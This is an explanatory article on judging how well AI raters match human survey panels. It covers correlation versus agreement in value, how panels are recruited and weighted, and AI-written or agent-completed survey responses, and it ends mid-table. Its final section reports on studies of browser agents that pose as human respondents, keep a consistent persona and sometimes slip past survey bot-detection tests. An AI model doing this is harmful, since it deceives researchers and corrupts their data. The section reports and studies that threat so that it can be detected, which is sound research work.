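# Measuring agreement between AI raters and human survey panels on subjective judgements

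## What is compared and what a study can claim

Much research in psychology, linguistics and computer science depends on people's ratings, such as how sad a film clip is, how wrong an act is or how attractive a face is. Collecting these ratings takes time and money, so researchers now often ask a large language model (a program trained on huge amounts of text to write replies to instructions) to supply them instead. To check the model, they have a group of people, the human panel, rate the same items and calculate how closely the two sets of ratings match. An item is anything that gets a rating, and the AI rater is the model together with a fixed prompt and a fixed way of turning its answers into numbers. The result is usually a single correlation, which is easy to overinterpret.

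### GPT-4 and 48 emotions

Suominen (2026), in *GPT-4 accurately predicts human emotions at phenomenological and neural levels*, a master's thesis from the University of Turku, compared OpenAI's GPT-4 with people on film clips and photographs. For the clips, 519 people watched short scenes, mostly from Hollywood films, in one set of 234 and another of 120. They rated how much each clip made them feel something, on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 9 (very much). The 48 items they could be asked about were 34 emotions, such as envy and relief, and 14 broader dimensions, such as safety and control. Each person rated between 30 and 39 clips on nine or ten of these items, which took about half an hour, and every clip received ten ratings on every emotion.

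GPT-4 was given the same question, but it could not process video at the time, so it received eight still frames from each clip and a transcript of any speech, without the music or tone of voice. It rated all 48 emotions in one reply. Suominen repeated each request ten times and averaged the answers.

The 519 people never saw the photographs. Suominen took 300 pictures from a published collection and used ratings that 124 volunteers had given in an earlier study. The ratings covered six basic emotions, plus valence (how pleasant the feeling is) and arousal (how stirred up the person is).

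With all clips and emotions pooled, GPT-4's ratings correlated with the average human ratings at 0.71 in the larger video set and 0.77 in the smaller one. For the photographs, the correlation was 0.80. Correlations for single emotions varied far more, from 0.20 for entrancement to 0.88 for empathic pain in the larger set, and disgust reached 0.95 in the smaller set. The model was a version of GPT-4.1 from April 2025, which is several generations old, so these numbers are a poor guide to current models. The study's design is much less dated, and most comparisons of this kind still follow it.

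### The table behind the number

The data from such a study form a table with a row for each item and a column for each rater. Suominen asked 48 questions about each clip, so each row in that study is one clip paired with one emotion. The larger video set has 11,232 rows and 315 columns for people. No person filled more than 390 cells, so the table is almost entirely empty. In the small example below, which uses invented numbers, six people and a model rate the sadness of five clips.

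| Clip | Ann | Ben | Cho | Dev | Eva | Fay | Item mean | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | – | 2 | – | 3 | – | 2 | 1 |
| B | – | 5 | – | 3 | – | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| C | 5 | 6 | – | – | 7 | – | 6 | 4 |
| D | – | – | 2 | 7 | – | 9 | 6 | 5 |
| E | 7 | – | – | 6 | 8 | – | 7 | 7 |

To calculate a correlation, the researcher averages the human ratings in each row to get the item mean, then pairs it with the model's rating. If the model answered several times, the researcher averages those answers too. The correlation uses only the last two columns.

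Averaging the ratings hides how much people disagreed. Clips C and D both have a mean of 6, but the people who saw C nearly agreed, while one viewer found D hardly sad and another found it very sad. This happens with real images too. Pombo, Igdalova and Pelli (2024), in *Consensus and contention in beauty judgment*, assembled images of a given average beauty on which 50 people either largely agreed or strongly disagreed. Averaging also removes the raters' identities, so we can no longer see whether, say, older viewers found clip D sadder than younger ones did. The number of ratings is lost too, so a mean of three ratings looks the same as a mean of three hundred.

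Averaging also makes people look more alike than they are. In *Intense Beauty Requires Intense Pleasure*, a study of beauty ratings for photographs, researchers repeatedly split the participants into random halves and found that the two halves' average ratings correlated at 0.976. Ratings from pairs of individual participants correlated at only about 0.40 on average. An AI rater that closely predicts a group's stable average rating for each item may still be a mediocre predictor of any one member's ratings.

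### Correlation and agreement in value

Correlation measures how closely two sets of ratings rise and fall together. For each item, take the panel's item mean and see how far it lies above or below the panel's average over all items. Do the same for the model, using the model's own average. If the clips that are unusually sad by the panel's standards are also unusually sad by the model's, the correlation is high. It runs from −1 (one set falls exactly as the other rises) through 0 (no straight-line relation) to 1. The usual version is Pearson's correlation coefficient:

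$$r = \frac{\sum_i (h_i - \bar{h})(m_i - \bar{m})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (h_i - \bar{h})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (m_i - \bar{m})^2}}$$

Here $h_i$ is the panel's mean for item $i$, $m_i$ is the model's rating of it, and $\bar{h}$ and $\bar{m}$ are the averages of the two columns. In the miniature the panel's average is 5 and the model's is 4. The panel's distances from its average are −3, −1, 1, 1 and 2, and the model's are −3, −1, 0, 1 and 3. Multiplying them pair by pair and adding up gives 17. The squared distances add up to 16 for the panel and 20 for the model, and the square root of 16 × 20 is about 17.9, so r is 17 / 17.9, or 0.95. (Other coefficients exist, some of which use only the rank order of the items.)

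The formula for r subtracts each column's average and divides by that column's variation, so r does not depend on how high the ratings are on average or how widely they are spread. In the miniature example, the model rates the clips one point lower than the panel on average. Adding a point to all its ratings would remove that gap but leave r at 0.95.

Agreement in value is how close two sets of ratings are to being the same numbers. Two sets can lack it even when they correlate perfectly. Suppose one thermometer always reads five degrees higher than another, so that it shows 10, 15, 20 and 25 when the other shows 5, 10, 15 and 20. Their correlation is 1, but they never show the same temperature. Either one can be used to find out whether today is warmer than yesterday, but at least one is wrong about the actual temperature, so it can't be relied on to tell whether the pipes will freeze.

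Two measures can correlate strongly and still disagree, as medical statisticians have pointed out for decades. In *Statistical methods for assessing agreement between two methods of clinical measurement*, Bland and Altman (1986) compared two meters that measure how fast a person can breathe out. Readings from 17 people correlated at 0.94, yet one person scored 178 litres a minute on one meter and 259 on the other. They explain that points along any rising straight line give a correlation of 1, but agreement is perfect only when the points fall on the line where both readings are equal.

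Language models regularly produce the thermometer pattern. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026), a model and 16 human experts scored answers from 1 to 5. On one dimension the rank correlation was fairly high, at 0.70, but the model's average score was 3.50 and the experts' was 4.59. Suominen put all ratings on a scale from 0 to 10 and found that GPT-4 typically rated photographs 1.34 points lower than people did on valence and 1.61 points higher on arousal. The signed bias is the average of such differences, model minus human. It can change from one set of pictures to another. In *Comparing ChatGPT and human ratings of affective images* (2026), which used a different collection, ChatGPT's ratings were lower than people's on both valence and arousal. A correction based on one collection could therefore make the bias worse on another.

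### Four claims

Researchers often conclude from a high correlation that a model orders items as people do, gives the same values, reproduces the spread of opinion (the distribution of different people's ratings of the same item), or can replace people in a study. A model that gives exactly the panel's values also gives the panel's order, and one that reproduces the whole distribution of ratings also reproduces the mean. Neither implication holds in reverse, and a correlation with item means is direct evidence only that the model orders items as people do.

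For some purposes, only the order of the ratings matters. A psychologist who wants the thirty saddest of 354 clips can take them from the top of the model's list, whatever their exact ratings. In brain imaging, the distances between ratings matter too, but adding a point to every rating would barely change the results. Suominen used scans of 97 people who had watched many of the same clips, and mapped where the brain signal rose and fell with the rating of an emotion. The maps from GPT-4's ratings correlated with the maps from human ratings at 0.91 on average. They were less alike after a strict statistical threshold was applied to decide which places counted as responding. On average, 80 per cent of the places that responded according to GPT-4's ratings also did so according to the human ratings, but for anxiety only 45 per cent did.

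Any use that involves a cut-off needs the model's ratings to match the panel's in value. Suppose an ethics committee wants a warning before every clip with a mean sadness of 6 or more. In the miniature, clips C, D and E would get a warning based on the panel's ratings, but only E would based on the model's, even though the two sets of ratings correlate at 0.95. The same problem arises when someone adds new pictures rated only by a model to an old picture database, because a 5 from the model and a 5 from the panel mean different things. In *Evaluating the capacity of large language models to interpret emotions in images*, GPT-4's numeric ratings correlated with people's at 0.72 for arousal, while its accuracy on a Likert scale, which has a small number of fixed answer options, was 0.57.

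A hospital choosing a film for its waiting room, by contrast, needs to know how much viewers' opinions vary. It can accept a film that makes everyone slightly wistful, but it wants to avoid one that most people shrug off and a few find unbearable. The model's single rating of clip D contains no information about this variation. Asking the model ten times doesn't by itself provide it, because the answers differ through randomness in how the model generates text, and there is no reason to expect that randomness to mirror the differences between viewers. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) estimates the set of perspectives instead of a single number.

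Whether a model can replace human raters depends on the study, which must reach the same conclusion with the model's ratings as with people's. Suominen paid participants more than 3,000 dollars for 260 hours of their time and about 100 dollars for GPT-4's ratings, and suggests that model estimates could at least partly replace human raters in large experiments of this type. For the brain maps, Suominen tested whether the conclusions held with the model's ratings, which is better evidence for replacement than any correlation between ratings. A study of whether men and women react differently to violent scenes could not use a single column of model ratings. Bland and Altman advise deciding in advance how large a difference between two instruments would be harmless, and this also applies when comparing a model with human raters.

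A popular argument for replacing human raters with a model is that the model matches the group average better than most individuals do. GPT-4 did so for more than nine in ten emotions in both of Suominen's video sets. However, this standard is easy to meet, because one person's judgement is a noisy estimate of the group's. In *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026), GPT-5, acting as judge, tracked the average of the other participants better than 29 of 36 individuals did, but the average of two randomly chosen participants did about as well as GPT-5. Adding more people improved the match substantially, while averaging more runs of the model helped only a little.

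### Why there is no answer key

The comparison with thermometers fails in one respect. Temperature has a true value, and so did the flow rate of each person who blew into Bland and Altman's meters, even though neither meter could be trusted to give it. How sad a clip makes people feel depends on who watches it. Here, a judgement is subjective when two attentive people can rate the same item differently without either making a mistake.

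Researchers can check whether such differences are more than carelessness by having people rate everything twice. If raters disagreed only because they were careless, they would contradict their own earlier ratings about as much as they contradict each other. In *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces*, participants who rated unfamiliar faces for gender correlated with themselves at 0.87 and with one another at 0.79, which left little room for personal taste. For dominance, the correlations were 0.62 and 0.37, so people held fairly steady views about which faces looked dominant, but those views differed from person to person. *Appreciation of singing and speaking voices is highly idiosyncratic* reports that the psychologist Hönekopp found only about half of the stable variation in ratings of facial attractiveness was common to the raters. Earlier work, which looked at averages,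 had presented attractiveness as largely shared.

Moral ratings are a harder case because philosophers dispute whether moral questions have correct answers. A panel provides evidence of what a group of people judge to be wrong but cannot settle that dispute, so a model that matches the panel has only been shown to agree with those people.

Researchers can also create an answer key by writing guidelines that set out a single view for raters to apply. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, call this approach prescriptive and distinguish it from the descriptive approach, which surveys what individual raters believe. Under the prescriptive approach a rating can be wrong, so it makes sense to speak of a model's accuracy. However, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* that raters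 who use a list of principles to choose the better of two chatbot answers still have a good deal of discretion, because the principles conflict in some cases and leave others undecided.

Subjective judgements have no answer key, so a study compares a model with a particular population, and a different population can give a different result for the same model. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, had one model rate 1,600 summaries of news articles for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance, and compared its ratings with those of two existing panels. The correlation with three experts was between 0.43 and 0.61, depending on the quality rated, while the correlation with five crowdworkers, people paid for small tasks online, was between 0.03 and 0.07. The crowdworkers were not answering at random, since each of them correlated with the average of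 the other four at more than 0.6, and the experts' averages predicted the crowd's ratings no better than the model did. Unlike the crowdworkers, the experts saw one another's first scores before rating a second time, so part of the gap may come from the procedure rather than the people. Whatever the cause, "agrees with humans" would be a fair summary only of the comparison with the experts.

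## Choosing the human panel

In Narayanan's study, a model that agreed fairly well with the experts hardly agreed with the crowdworkers at all. Before recruiting anybody, a researcher therefore has to decide whose judgement the model should match. This group, the target population, depends on how the ratings will be used. An ethics committee that wants warnings on film clips for first-year students needs to know how such students react. A streaming service needs a panel of its own subscribers, who may live in thirty countries. A newspaper that wants to sort good summaries from bad ones may care only about what editors think, in which case even a perfectly representative sample of the public would be the wrong panel.

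A panel can be sampled from a specific population, such as "adults living in the United Kingdom who read English, in autumn 2026", but not from "humans" in general. A description that specific also lets readers see who is missing.

### Ways of recruiting a panel

In a probability sample, the researcher draws people at random from a list that covers nearly the whole population, which in the United States is usually the postal service's list of addresses. Standing panels such as the American Trends Panel and KnowledgePanel are recruited this way, and are relatively expensive according to slides from the National Academies (2024). A random draw gives every kind of person a chance to be included, even kinds that nobody thought to count. Its weakness is that people can refuse to take part. Pew Research Center notes in *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* that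 researchers know the chance of selecting a given address, but not the chance that the person living there will join the panel or answer.

Other panels are opt-in, meaning people volunteer, often after seeing an advertisement or an offer of rewards. In a quota sample, the survey company controls the mix of volunteers by setting a target for each group, say 120 women aged 35 to 54, and closing the group once it is full. A convenience sample has no targets and consists of whoever is available, such as a lecturer's students.

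The "representative sample" option on a recruitment website is a quota sample of that website's users. Prolific, which recruits people for paid studies, offers it for the UK and the US. According to Prolific, the standard version matches the population on age, sex and ethnicity, and other versions replace ethnicity with political affiliation or, in the UK, region. Five age bands, two sexes and five ethnic groups make 50 subgroups, and Prolific fills the places in each mostly first come, first served. The smallest permitted sample is 300 people, or six per subgroup on average. In a sample of that size, a subgroup that makes up 0.2 per cent of the country should get 0.6 of a person, which the software rounds up to one, so a single participant may represent the whole subgroup.

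| Type of panel | How people get in | What matches the population | What may differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability sample | Random draw from a nearly complete list | Everything, on average, among the people invited | Who agrees to take part |
| Quota sample | Volunteers, until each group is full | Characteristics with quotas, such as age, sex, region or education | Everything else |
| Platform "representative sample" | Users of one website, until each group is full | On Prolific, age and sex, plus ethnicity, political affiliation or region | Education, income, religion, familiarity with technology, reasons for joining the site |
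| Convenience sample | Whoever is available | Nothing by design | Everything |

In 2021, Pew Research Center tested how much the recruitment method matters by giving the same questionnaire to 29,937 US adults in three probability panels and three opt-in samples. It then compared the results with official figures on 28 topics such as voting, health and family life. The probability panels were off by 2.6 percentage points on average and the opt-in samples by 5.8, even though the opt-in samples had quotas for age, gender, ethnicity and education, and Pew weighted all six samples the same way. For adults under 30, the average opt-in error was 11.2 points. Much of the opt-in error seems to have come from people who barely read the questions. About 8 per cent of the opt-in respondents answered yes to at least ten of 16 yes-or-no questions, compared with 1 or 2 per cent in the probability panels.

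In an earlier Pew Research Center study of ten samples, a close demographic match to the population did not strongly predict accurate answers. A sample can contain the right number of 25-year-olds and still mislead if the 25-year-olds who join survey websites are unusual for their age. For reasons like this, the American Association for Public Opinion Research advises against calling opt-in samples representative, as the pollster Langer (2026) reminded its annual conference in *Opt-in Online Research*. The term is harmless if it means only that a panel matches a named population on characteristics that the researcher states.

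Enns and Marshall (2026) argue in *Probability-Based Samples Can No Longer Serve as the Heuristic* that a probability sample no longer guarantees accurate results. They have a commercial interest, since they work for Verasight, a firm that conducts both probability and opt-in surveys. But one example in Pew's own data supports them. All three probability panels overestimated turnout in the 2020 presidential election by 8 or 9 points, while two of the opt-in samples came within a point of the true figure.

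Opt-in sources also differ from one another. *Representativeness and response validity across nine opt-in online samples* compared 13,053 respondents from nine of them. Samples recruited to demographic quotas came closest to a national benchmark survey on both attitudes and demographics, but their members answered less carefully, perhaps because most of them used mobile phones. Prolific's respondents were among the most careful. Two simple attention checks at the start of the questionnaire improved the quality of the answers without making the samples less representative. Researchers who need people to watch a clip and think about it might reasonably accept some loss of demographic accuracy to get more careful answers, though they also have to exclude participants who use AI to write their answers.

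### Ipsos and Prolific

Two samples of American adults can match the census on age and sex and still give different answers. Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026) showed this in *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*, using a Sentience Institute survey on AI. In November and December 2024, they asked 1,099 US adults from Ipsos and other leading survey panels the same questions as 1,510 from Prolific's representative option.

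The samples differed on most characteristics that Prolific doesn't match. In the Prolific sample, 0.7 per cent had not finished high school, compared with 10.4 per cent of the Ipsos sample. About 6 per cent of the Prolific sample reported an income of 100,000 dollars or more, compared with 47 per cent of the Ipsos sample and 39 per cent in the census figures. The Prolific sample was also more liberal and less religious, and 64 per cent of its members had talked with an AI or a robot, compared with 29 per cent of the Ipsos sample.

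After weighting, the Ipsos and Prolific samples still differed significantly on 82 per cent of the survey's items. In the Ipsos sample, 66 per cent supported a ban on developing sentient AI (AI that can have feelings), compared with 57 per cent on Prolific. Prolific users also showed less moral concern for AI and saw it as less of a threat.

The 82 per cent figure shows how widespread the differences were, but is a poor guide to their size. A difference is statistically significant when chance in who was sampled would rarely produce one as large, and with more than a thousand people in each sample, even quite small differences pass that test. Pauketat and colleagues weighted the Ipsos answers by age, sex, region, ethnicity, education and income, but the Prolific answers only by age, sex and ethnicity, because these are the characteristics that Prolific itself tries to match. The comparison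 is therefore a fair test of what a researcher gets from Prolific's option, but not of what weighting by more characteristics could achieve.

To see whether weighting could close the gap, Pauketat and colleagues estimated how much of it came from differences in the samples' make-up, including age, sex, income, politics and experience with AI. These differences accounted for 4.3 per cent of the gap in moral concern and −44 per cent of the gap in how much mind people attributed to AI. The negative figure means that, given the samples' make-up, the Prolific average should have been higher than the Ipsos one, but it was lower (40.6 against 45.6). Prolific users had seen and read more about AI, and within the samples, people with more of this exposure attributed more mind to it. Screening out AI enthusiasts would not have made the Prolific sample match the Ipsos one. Most of the difference between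 the samples came from something the survey had not measured.

The Ipsos figures are not necessarily right. That sample is also matched by quota, though on more characteristics, and nobody knows the true level of support for a ban. When a reader of the forum version, *Prolific data may misestimate some AI attitudes*, asked about cost, Pauketat guessed that Ipsos was 40 to 50 per cent more expensive and took perhaps twice as long. She declined to say which sample was better, because any online sample may have unmeasured biases. A researcher at Prolific has also discussed this issue.

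The survey also asked for opinions about policy and technology, whereas a typical study of an AI rater asks people to react to a picture, a clip or a short text. Views on banning sentient AI probably depend more on people's politics and what they have read than ratings of how sad a film scene is. The 9-point gap is a reason to be careful about samples in general, but it is a poor estimate of the error to expect in ratings of film clips.

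### Which sampling errors change a correlation

A biased panel doesn't always bias the result. A correlation ignores constant differences, so it changes only if the panel's bias varies between items. The table illustrates this with the five clips from the earlier example, comparing the model's ratings with the item means of the original panel and of two other invented panels.

| Clip | Model | Original panel | Panel that rates everything one point higher | Panel that differs on clips A and E |
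|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| B | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| C | 4 | 6 | 7 | 6 |
| D | 5 | 6 | 7 | 6 |
| E | 7 | 7 | 8 | 5 |
| Average | 4 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| Signed bias of the model | – | −1 | −2 | −1 |
| Correlation with the model | – | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.56 |

A researcher who had recruited the more emotional panel would report the correct correlation but double the correct bias. That error doesn't matter for ranking the clips, but it does for applying the ethics committee's cut-off of 6. The panel in the last column would give the correct bias but a badly wrong correlation.

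The gap between Ipsos and Prolific looks partly like a constant shift. The Prolific averages were 0.19 to 0.31 points lower than the Ipsos averages on four of the survey's scales, which cover how people should treat sentient AI, caution in developing it, activism on its behalf and the threat from AI. The four averages came in the same order in both samples, so a model's correlation with them would hardly depend on which sample the researcher used. Four averages are too few to prove much, but they illustrate how two samples can differ significantly on many measures and still give a similar correlation.

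Narayanan describes a similar pattern in DICES, a dataset in which people from different demographic groups rated a chatbot's replies for safety. The groups differed in how readily they called a reply unsafe, rather than in which replies they objected to.

When each person rates only some of the items, a constant shift in ratings can become an error about particular items. Nobody in Suominen's study saw more than 39 clips, so a participant who gave everything a 9 would raise the means of only the clips they rated. If graduates happen to rate one half of the clips and non-graduates the other half, a general difference between the two groups will look like a difference between the clips. Assigning clips at random within each group gives every clip roughly the same mix of raters. With ten ratings per clip, however, chance will still leave some clips with an odd mix, even if the whole panel matches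 the census exactly.

### Experts and crowdworkers

Narayanan's two panels gave extremely different ratings to particular items. The ratings came from SummEval, a collection of summaries of the same 100 news articles by 16 computer programs. The SummEval paper had already noted that the two panels' averages were almost unrelated, and it used the experts' ratings from then on.

Because each summary belongs to one program and one article, Narayanan could ask where the variation in each panel's ratings came from. The measure is called eta squared (η²). It is the share of the variation in ratings that remains when each rating is replaced by the average of its group. An invented case with two programs and two articles shows how it works:

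| Summary | Experts' mean | Crowd's mean |
|---|---|---|
| Program X, article 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Program X, article 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Program Y, article 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Program Y, article 2 | 2 | 2 |

These experts prefer program X for every article, so the program accounts for all the variation in their ratings. The crowd's ratings vary only with the article. The correlation between the two columns is 0, although neither panel is careless or inconsistent.

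The real ratings showed the same pattern, but less clearly. The program accounted for 18 to 34 per cent of the variation in the experts' ratings, depending on the quality they were rating, and about 1 per cent of the variation in the crowd's, the same as when Narayanan shuffled the ratings at random. The article accounted for 11 to 16 per cent of the crowd's variation, compared with about 6 per cent after shuffling. The model resembled the experts, with the program accounting for 32 to 45 per cent of its variation. The crowdworkers must have been responding to something that all 16 summaries of an article share, perhaps how much they liked the story, but the study doesn't establish what.

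A routine reliability check would have missed the problem. Reliability is the share of the variation in item means that would recur with a new panel from the same population. For coherence, it was 0.79 for the experts and 0.83 for the crowd, so both panels looked sound. But a panel can be reliable without measuring what the researcher had in mind. Anyone using ratings to compare programs should therefore check that they differ between programs at all.

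Some obvious explanations for the gap don't fit the data. Narayanan tried models with between 0.5 and 32 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The average correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, but the correlation with the crowd never exceeded about 0.05. The length of the summaries hardly affected the crowd's ratings. The crowdworkers also weren't simply judging overall quality whatever the question, because their overall scores correlated with the experts' overall scores at only 0.07.

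The cause of the gap is unknown. Both panels had the same instructions, so the experts' knowledge, their second round of rating, or both could be responsible. The study is not evidence that crowdworkers do poor work in general, and it covers only one dataset, one family of models and one prompt. Repeating it is difficult because, of the 13 datasets Narayanan examined, only SummEval had all the item-level data the analysis needed. Several of the others don't separate the ratings that two identifiable groups gave the same items, and some publish only a merged result. Researchers who publish ratings should record which panel each one came from, so that others can run this check.

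### Weighting and effective sample size

If a panel has the wrong mix of people, the researcher can give some members more weight than others. Suppose graduates are a quarter of the population but half of a panel of 1,000. Giving each graduate a weight of 1 and everyone else a weight of 3 restores the right proportions. If the 500 graduates rate the sadness of a clip at 4 on average and the other 500 rate it at 6, the plain mean is 5, while the weighted mean is (500 × 4 + 1,500 × 6) / 2,000, or 5.5.

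Weighting costs precision, because the mean now depends mostly on half of the panel. The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted people who would give an equally precise mean. The statistician Leslie Kish devised a simple way to estimate it, in which $w_j$ is the weight of person $j$:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_j w_j\right)^2}{\sum_j w_j^2}$$

In the example, the weights add up to 2,000, which squared is 4,000,000. The squared weights add up to 500 × 1 + 500 × 9 = 5,000. Dividing 4,000,000 by 5,000 gives 800, so the 1,000 people count as 800.

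Weighting also reduces the effective number of ratings for each item. A clip with ten ratings, five of weight 1 and five of weight 3, effectively has eight. The loss is much larger when weights are extreme. If nine raters have a weight of 1 and the tenth has a weight of 20, the ten ratings count as about two, and the item mean mostly reflects one person's opinion. Kalton, Brick and Lê, in *Estimating components of design effects for use in sample design*, suggest merging groups or trimming the largest weights when weighting reduces precision too much. Either step brings back some of the imbalance that the weights were meant to correct.

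Kish's formula assumes that the weights are unrelated to the ratings. Kalton and colleagues give an extreme case in which it fails. If a researcher weights a sample to contain the right share of women and then uses it to estimate the share of women, the estimate has no sampling error, but the formula still gives a loss of precision. Similarly, if graduates and others rate a clip very differently, weighting by education may reduce precision less than the formula implies, or even increase it.

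A large effective sample does not protect against bias. For the Sentience Institute's survey, Pauketat and colleagues report effective sample sizes of 1,023 for Ipsos and 1,269 for Prolific. The Prolific sample was more precise by this measure, but the 9-point gap on the ban remained. Weighting can correct the proportion of graduates in a panel, but it can't make graduates who joined a survey website represent those who never would. *The Accuracy of Measurements* compared probability and opt-in samples and found the opt-in samples least accurate after demographic weighting. Langer cites eight studies as evidence that such adjustments don't consistently make opt-in surveys more accurate.

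### What one national mean hides

Even a perfectly weighted national mean can hide a group whose ratings differ from the majority's. Suppose that four fifths of a country would give the five clips the original panel's means of 2, 4, 6, 6 and 7, while the remaining fifth would give them 6, 6, 5, 4 and 4. The national means would be 2.8, 4.4, 5.8, 5.6 and 6.4. The model's ratings correlate with these at 0.94, but with the minority's means at −0.89. A report that the model "agrees with the public" would be true of the average but misleading about the minority, whose mean ratings run nearly opposite to the model's.

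Real groups rarely disagree that sharply, but their differences can still matter. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) had 1,500 people talk to 21 language models in late 2023 and rate the replies on a slider from "terrible" to "perfect". They recruited participants through Prolific, including UK and US samples matched to the census on age, ethnicity and gender. After collecting the data, they still found some skew in these samples, which they could only partly correct.

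The models in PRISM are now obsolete, but the regional differences in their rankings are still informative. One model ranked four places lower among US participants than overall, another ranked seven places lower in Asia, and a third ranked seven places higher in Africa. Some of this variation is probably noise, because rankings also varied considerably between random groups of 100 people. In HUMAINE, a later and much larger project listed by Prolific, 23,404 people compared 28 models, and preferences also varied between demographic groups.

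Kirk and colleagues also simulated what happens when one group chooses for everyone. They repeatedly drew 100 people from the US sample, picked the model those people rated highest, and calculated how well it suited others. When all 100 were white, the chosen model suited the population as a whole at least as well as one chosen by a representative 100, but non-white participants were worse off, which the national average did not show. Even the most popular model would have been the first choice only 45 per cent of the time when shown alongside three others.

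To find such differences, a researcher needs enough ratings of each item from each group, which a census-matched panel seldom provides. In a panel of 300, a group that makes up a fifth of the population has 60 members, and if each person rates a tenth of the items, each item gets about six ratings from that group. Weighting doesn't help. In the nine-sample study's experiments, weights recovered the average effect for the whole population, but not how the effect differed between groups.

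The usual solution is to recruit more people from the smaller group than its share of the population would require, then give them less weight when calculating the national mean. This makes the national mean less precise. Kalton and colleagues give the example of a country with 80 per cent of its people in one region and 20 per cent in the other. Surveying 1,000 people in each region gives equally precise results for both, but the national result is only as precise as one from a simple random sample of 1,471 people. That loss is reasonable if it shows whether the model agrees with both groups. A researcher who can't recruit enough people from both could recruit one group properly and limit the claim to that group.

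## Checking that the two sets of ratings are independent

Comparing an AI rater with a human panel assumes that the two sets of ratings were produced independently. They may not be if some panel members had a chatbot answer for them, or if the model's training text included the published human ratings, which the model could then repeat instead of judging the items. Either problem can make the agreement look better than it is.

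### How common AI-written answers are

Some participants paste a survey question into a chatbot and copy the reply back. In July and August 2025, Xu and Malkin (2026, *A Penny for Your Prompts*) looked for them by giving a five-minute survey about drones and privacy to 50 people from Prolific and 49 from Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), an older website for small paid tasks. They logged copying and pasting, and flagged anyone who copied at least ten words of the survey and pasted at least ten words from elsewhere, anyone who pasted at least once per open-ended question, and anyone who admitted at the end to having used AI. They flagged 8 per cent of the Prolific participants and 83.7 per cent of those on MTurk.

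The gap between the two sites is far too large to be due to chance, but the exact figures are uncertain. The 8 per cent represents four people out of 50, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 19 per cent. Xu and Malkin also couldn't confirm who had used AI. On MTurk, 41 per cent of the participants had closely related internet addresses, so some of the 49 may have been working together.

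The pasting rules apply only to open-ended answers, and the flagged participants may have treated the multiple-choice questions differently. Only 67 per cent of them passed a simple comprehension question, compared with 91 per cent of the others. The chatbots that Xu and Malkin tried all got it right, so many of the flagged participants probably clicked through the multiple-choice questions themselves without reading them.

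Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) had better evidence in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, because they could see what people had asked ChatGPT. They obtained the chat histories of 408 Prolific participants who used ChatGPT at least weekly, and matched them by time to 712,930 submissions to Prolific studies between December 2022 and February 2026. ChatGPT contributed to an answer in 1 per cent of the submissions, with no detectable rise over the period. Although 68 per cent of the participants used it this way at least once, 5 per cent of them accounted for 64 per cent of the cases.

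The true figure for Prolific could be higher, because 77 per cent of these participants also used other chatbots, whose histories the researchers didn't have. It could also be lower, because the study left out people who rarely use ChatGPT. The 1 per cent is compatible with Xu and Malkin's 8 per cent, because their survey had several open-ended questions, where pasting is more likely, while the chat histories cover every kind of study.

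### The dispute over survey-taking agents

A participant can also hand the whole survey to an agent, a program that uses a language model to operate a web browser by itself. Westwood (2025) built one and argued in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* that it endangers the whole field. His university, Dartmouth, reports in *Sean Westwood Wins PNAS Prize for AI Polling Study* (2026) that the agent keeps up a consistent persona and evades nearly all existing detection methods. In seven national polls before the 2024 US election, 10 to 52 fake responses would have been enough to change the predicted winner.

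In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) object that completing one survey is much easier than keeping an account on a recruitment site that checks identities and tracks behaviour across studies. They also complain that Westwood treats people who consult a chatbot and fully automatic agents as one problem, and that he hasn't released his code. PNAS, which published Westwood's paper, rejected their reply. One co-author of the reply, Andrew Gordon, works for Prolific, and another used to advise it.

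Gordon also led a Prolific-funded study, described in Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026). The study flagged fewer than 1 per cent of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but 16 per cent of 400 responses from MTurk. Westwood declined an invitation to collaborate. He points to Prolific's financial interest and says outsiders can't verify the results because the company hasn't let them test its detection tool.

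*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, October 2026) provides better evidence. It presents a set of tests for detecting AI agents and reports how 211 people who took the survey in person did on them. The five best tests together flagged 2.4 per cent of these people and every commercial agent that worked from simple instructions. Among online respondents, the share that failed at least one test ranged from 6 per cent on Prolific to 41 per cent in a sample from MTurk. The tests also caught agents running an improved version of Westwood's instructions whenever they worked without human help. One agent escaped detection because its designer knew all the tests, but it cost 6.23 dollars per survey to run and would have earned 1 dollar.

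These results support the view of Westwood's critics that agents are uncommon at present, at least on the better platforms. The argument from cost may not hold for long, though. Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, tested nine agents, three of which ran on a powerful desktop computer and cost only the electricity to run. Those three passed most of the checks and sometimes did better than commercial agents. A researcher planning a study for 2027 shouldn't assume that the low figures for Prolific will still apply.

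### Text is easier to check than ratings

Rilla and colleagues point out that most current checks for AI examine how a respondent gets through a survey, for example whether they set off an automatic bot detector or obey hidden instructions. Written answers can be a stronger signal, but a rating study may collect only numbers. Rilla and colleagues compared their agents with 3,242 people from Prolific who had taken the same survey. Every agent's free-text answers clearly differed from the human ones, but its response times and its 0-to-10 ratings did not.

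| Study | What it looked for | Evidence | Does it cover ratings? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and Malkin | People using a chatbot | Copying and pasting, own admission | Not directly |
| Sehgal and colleagues | People using ChatGPT | Chat histories | Yes, along with text |
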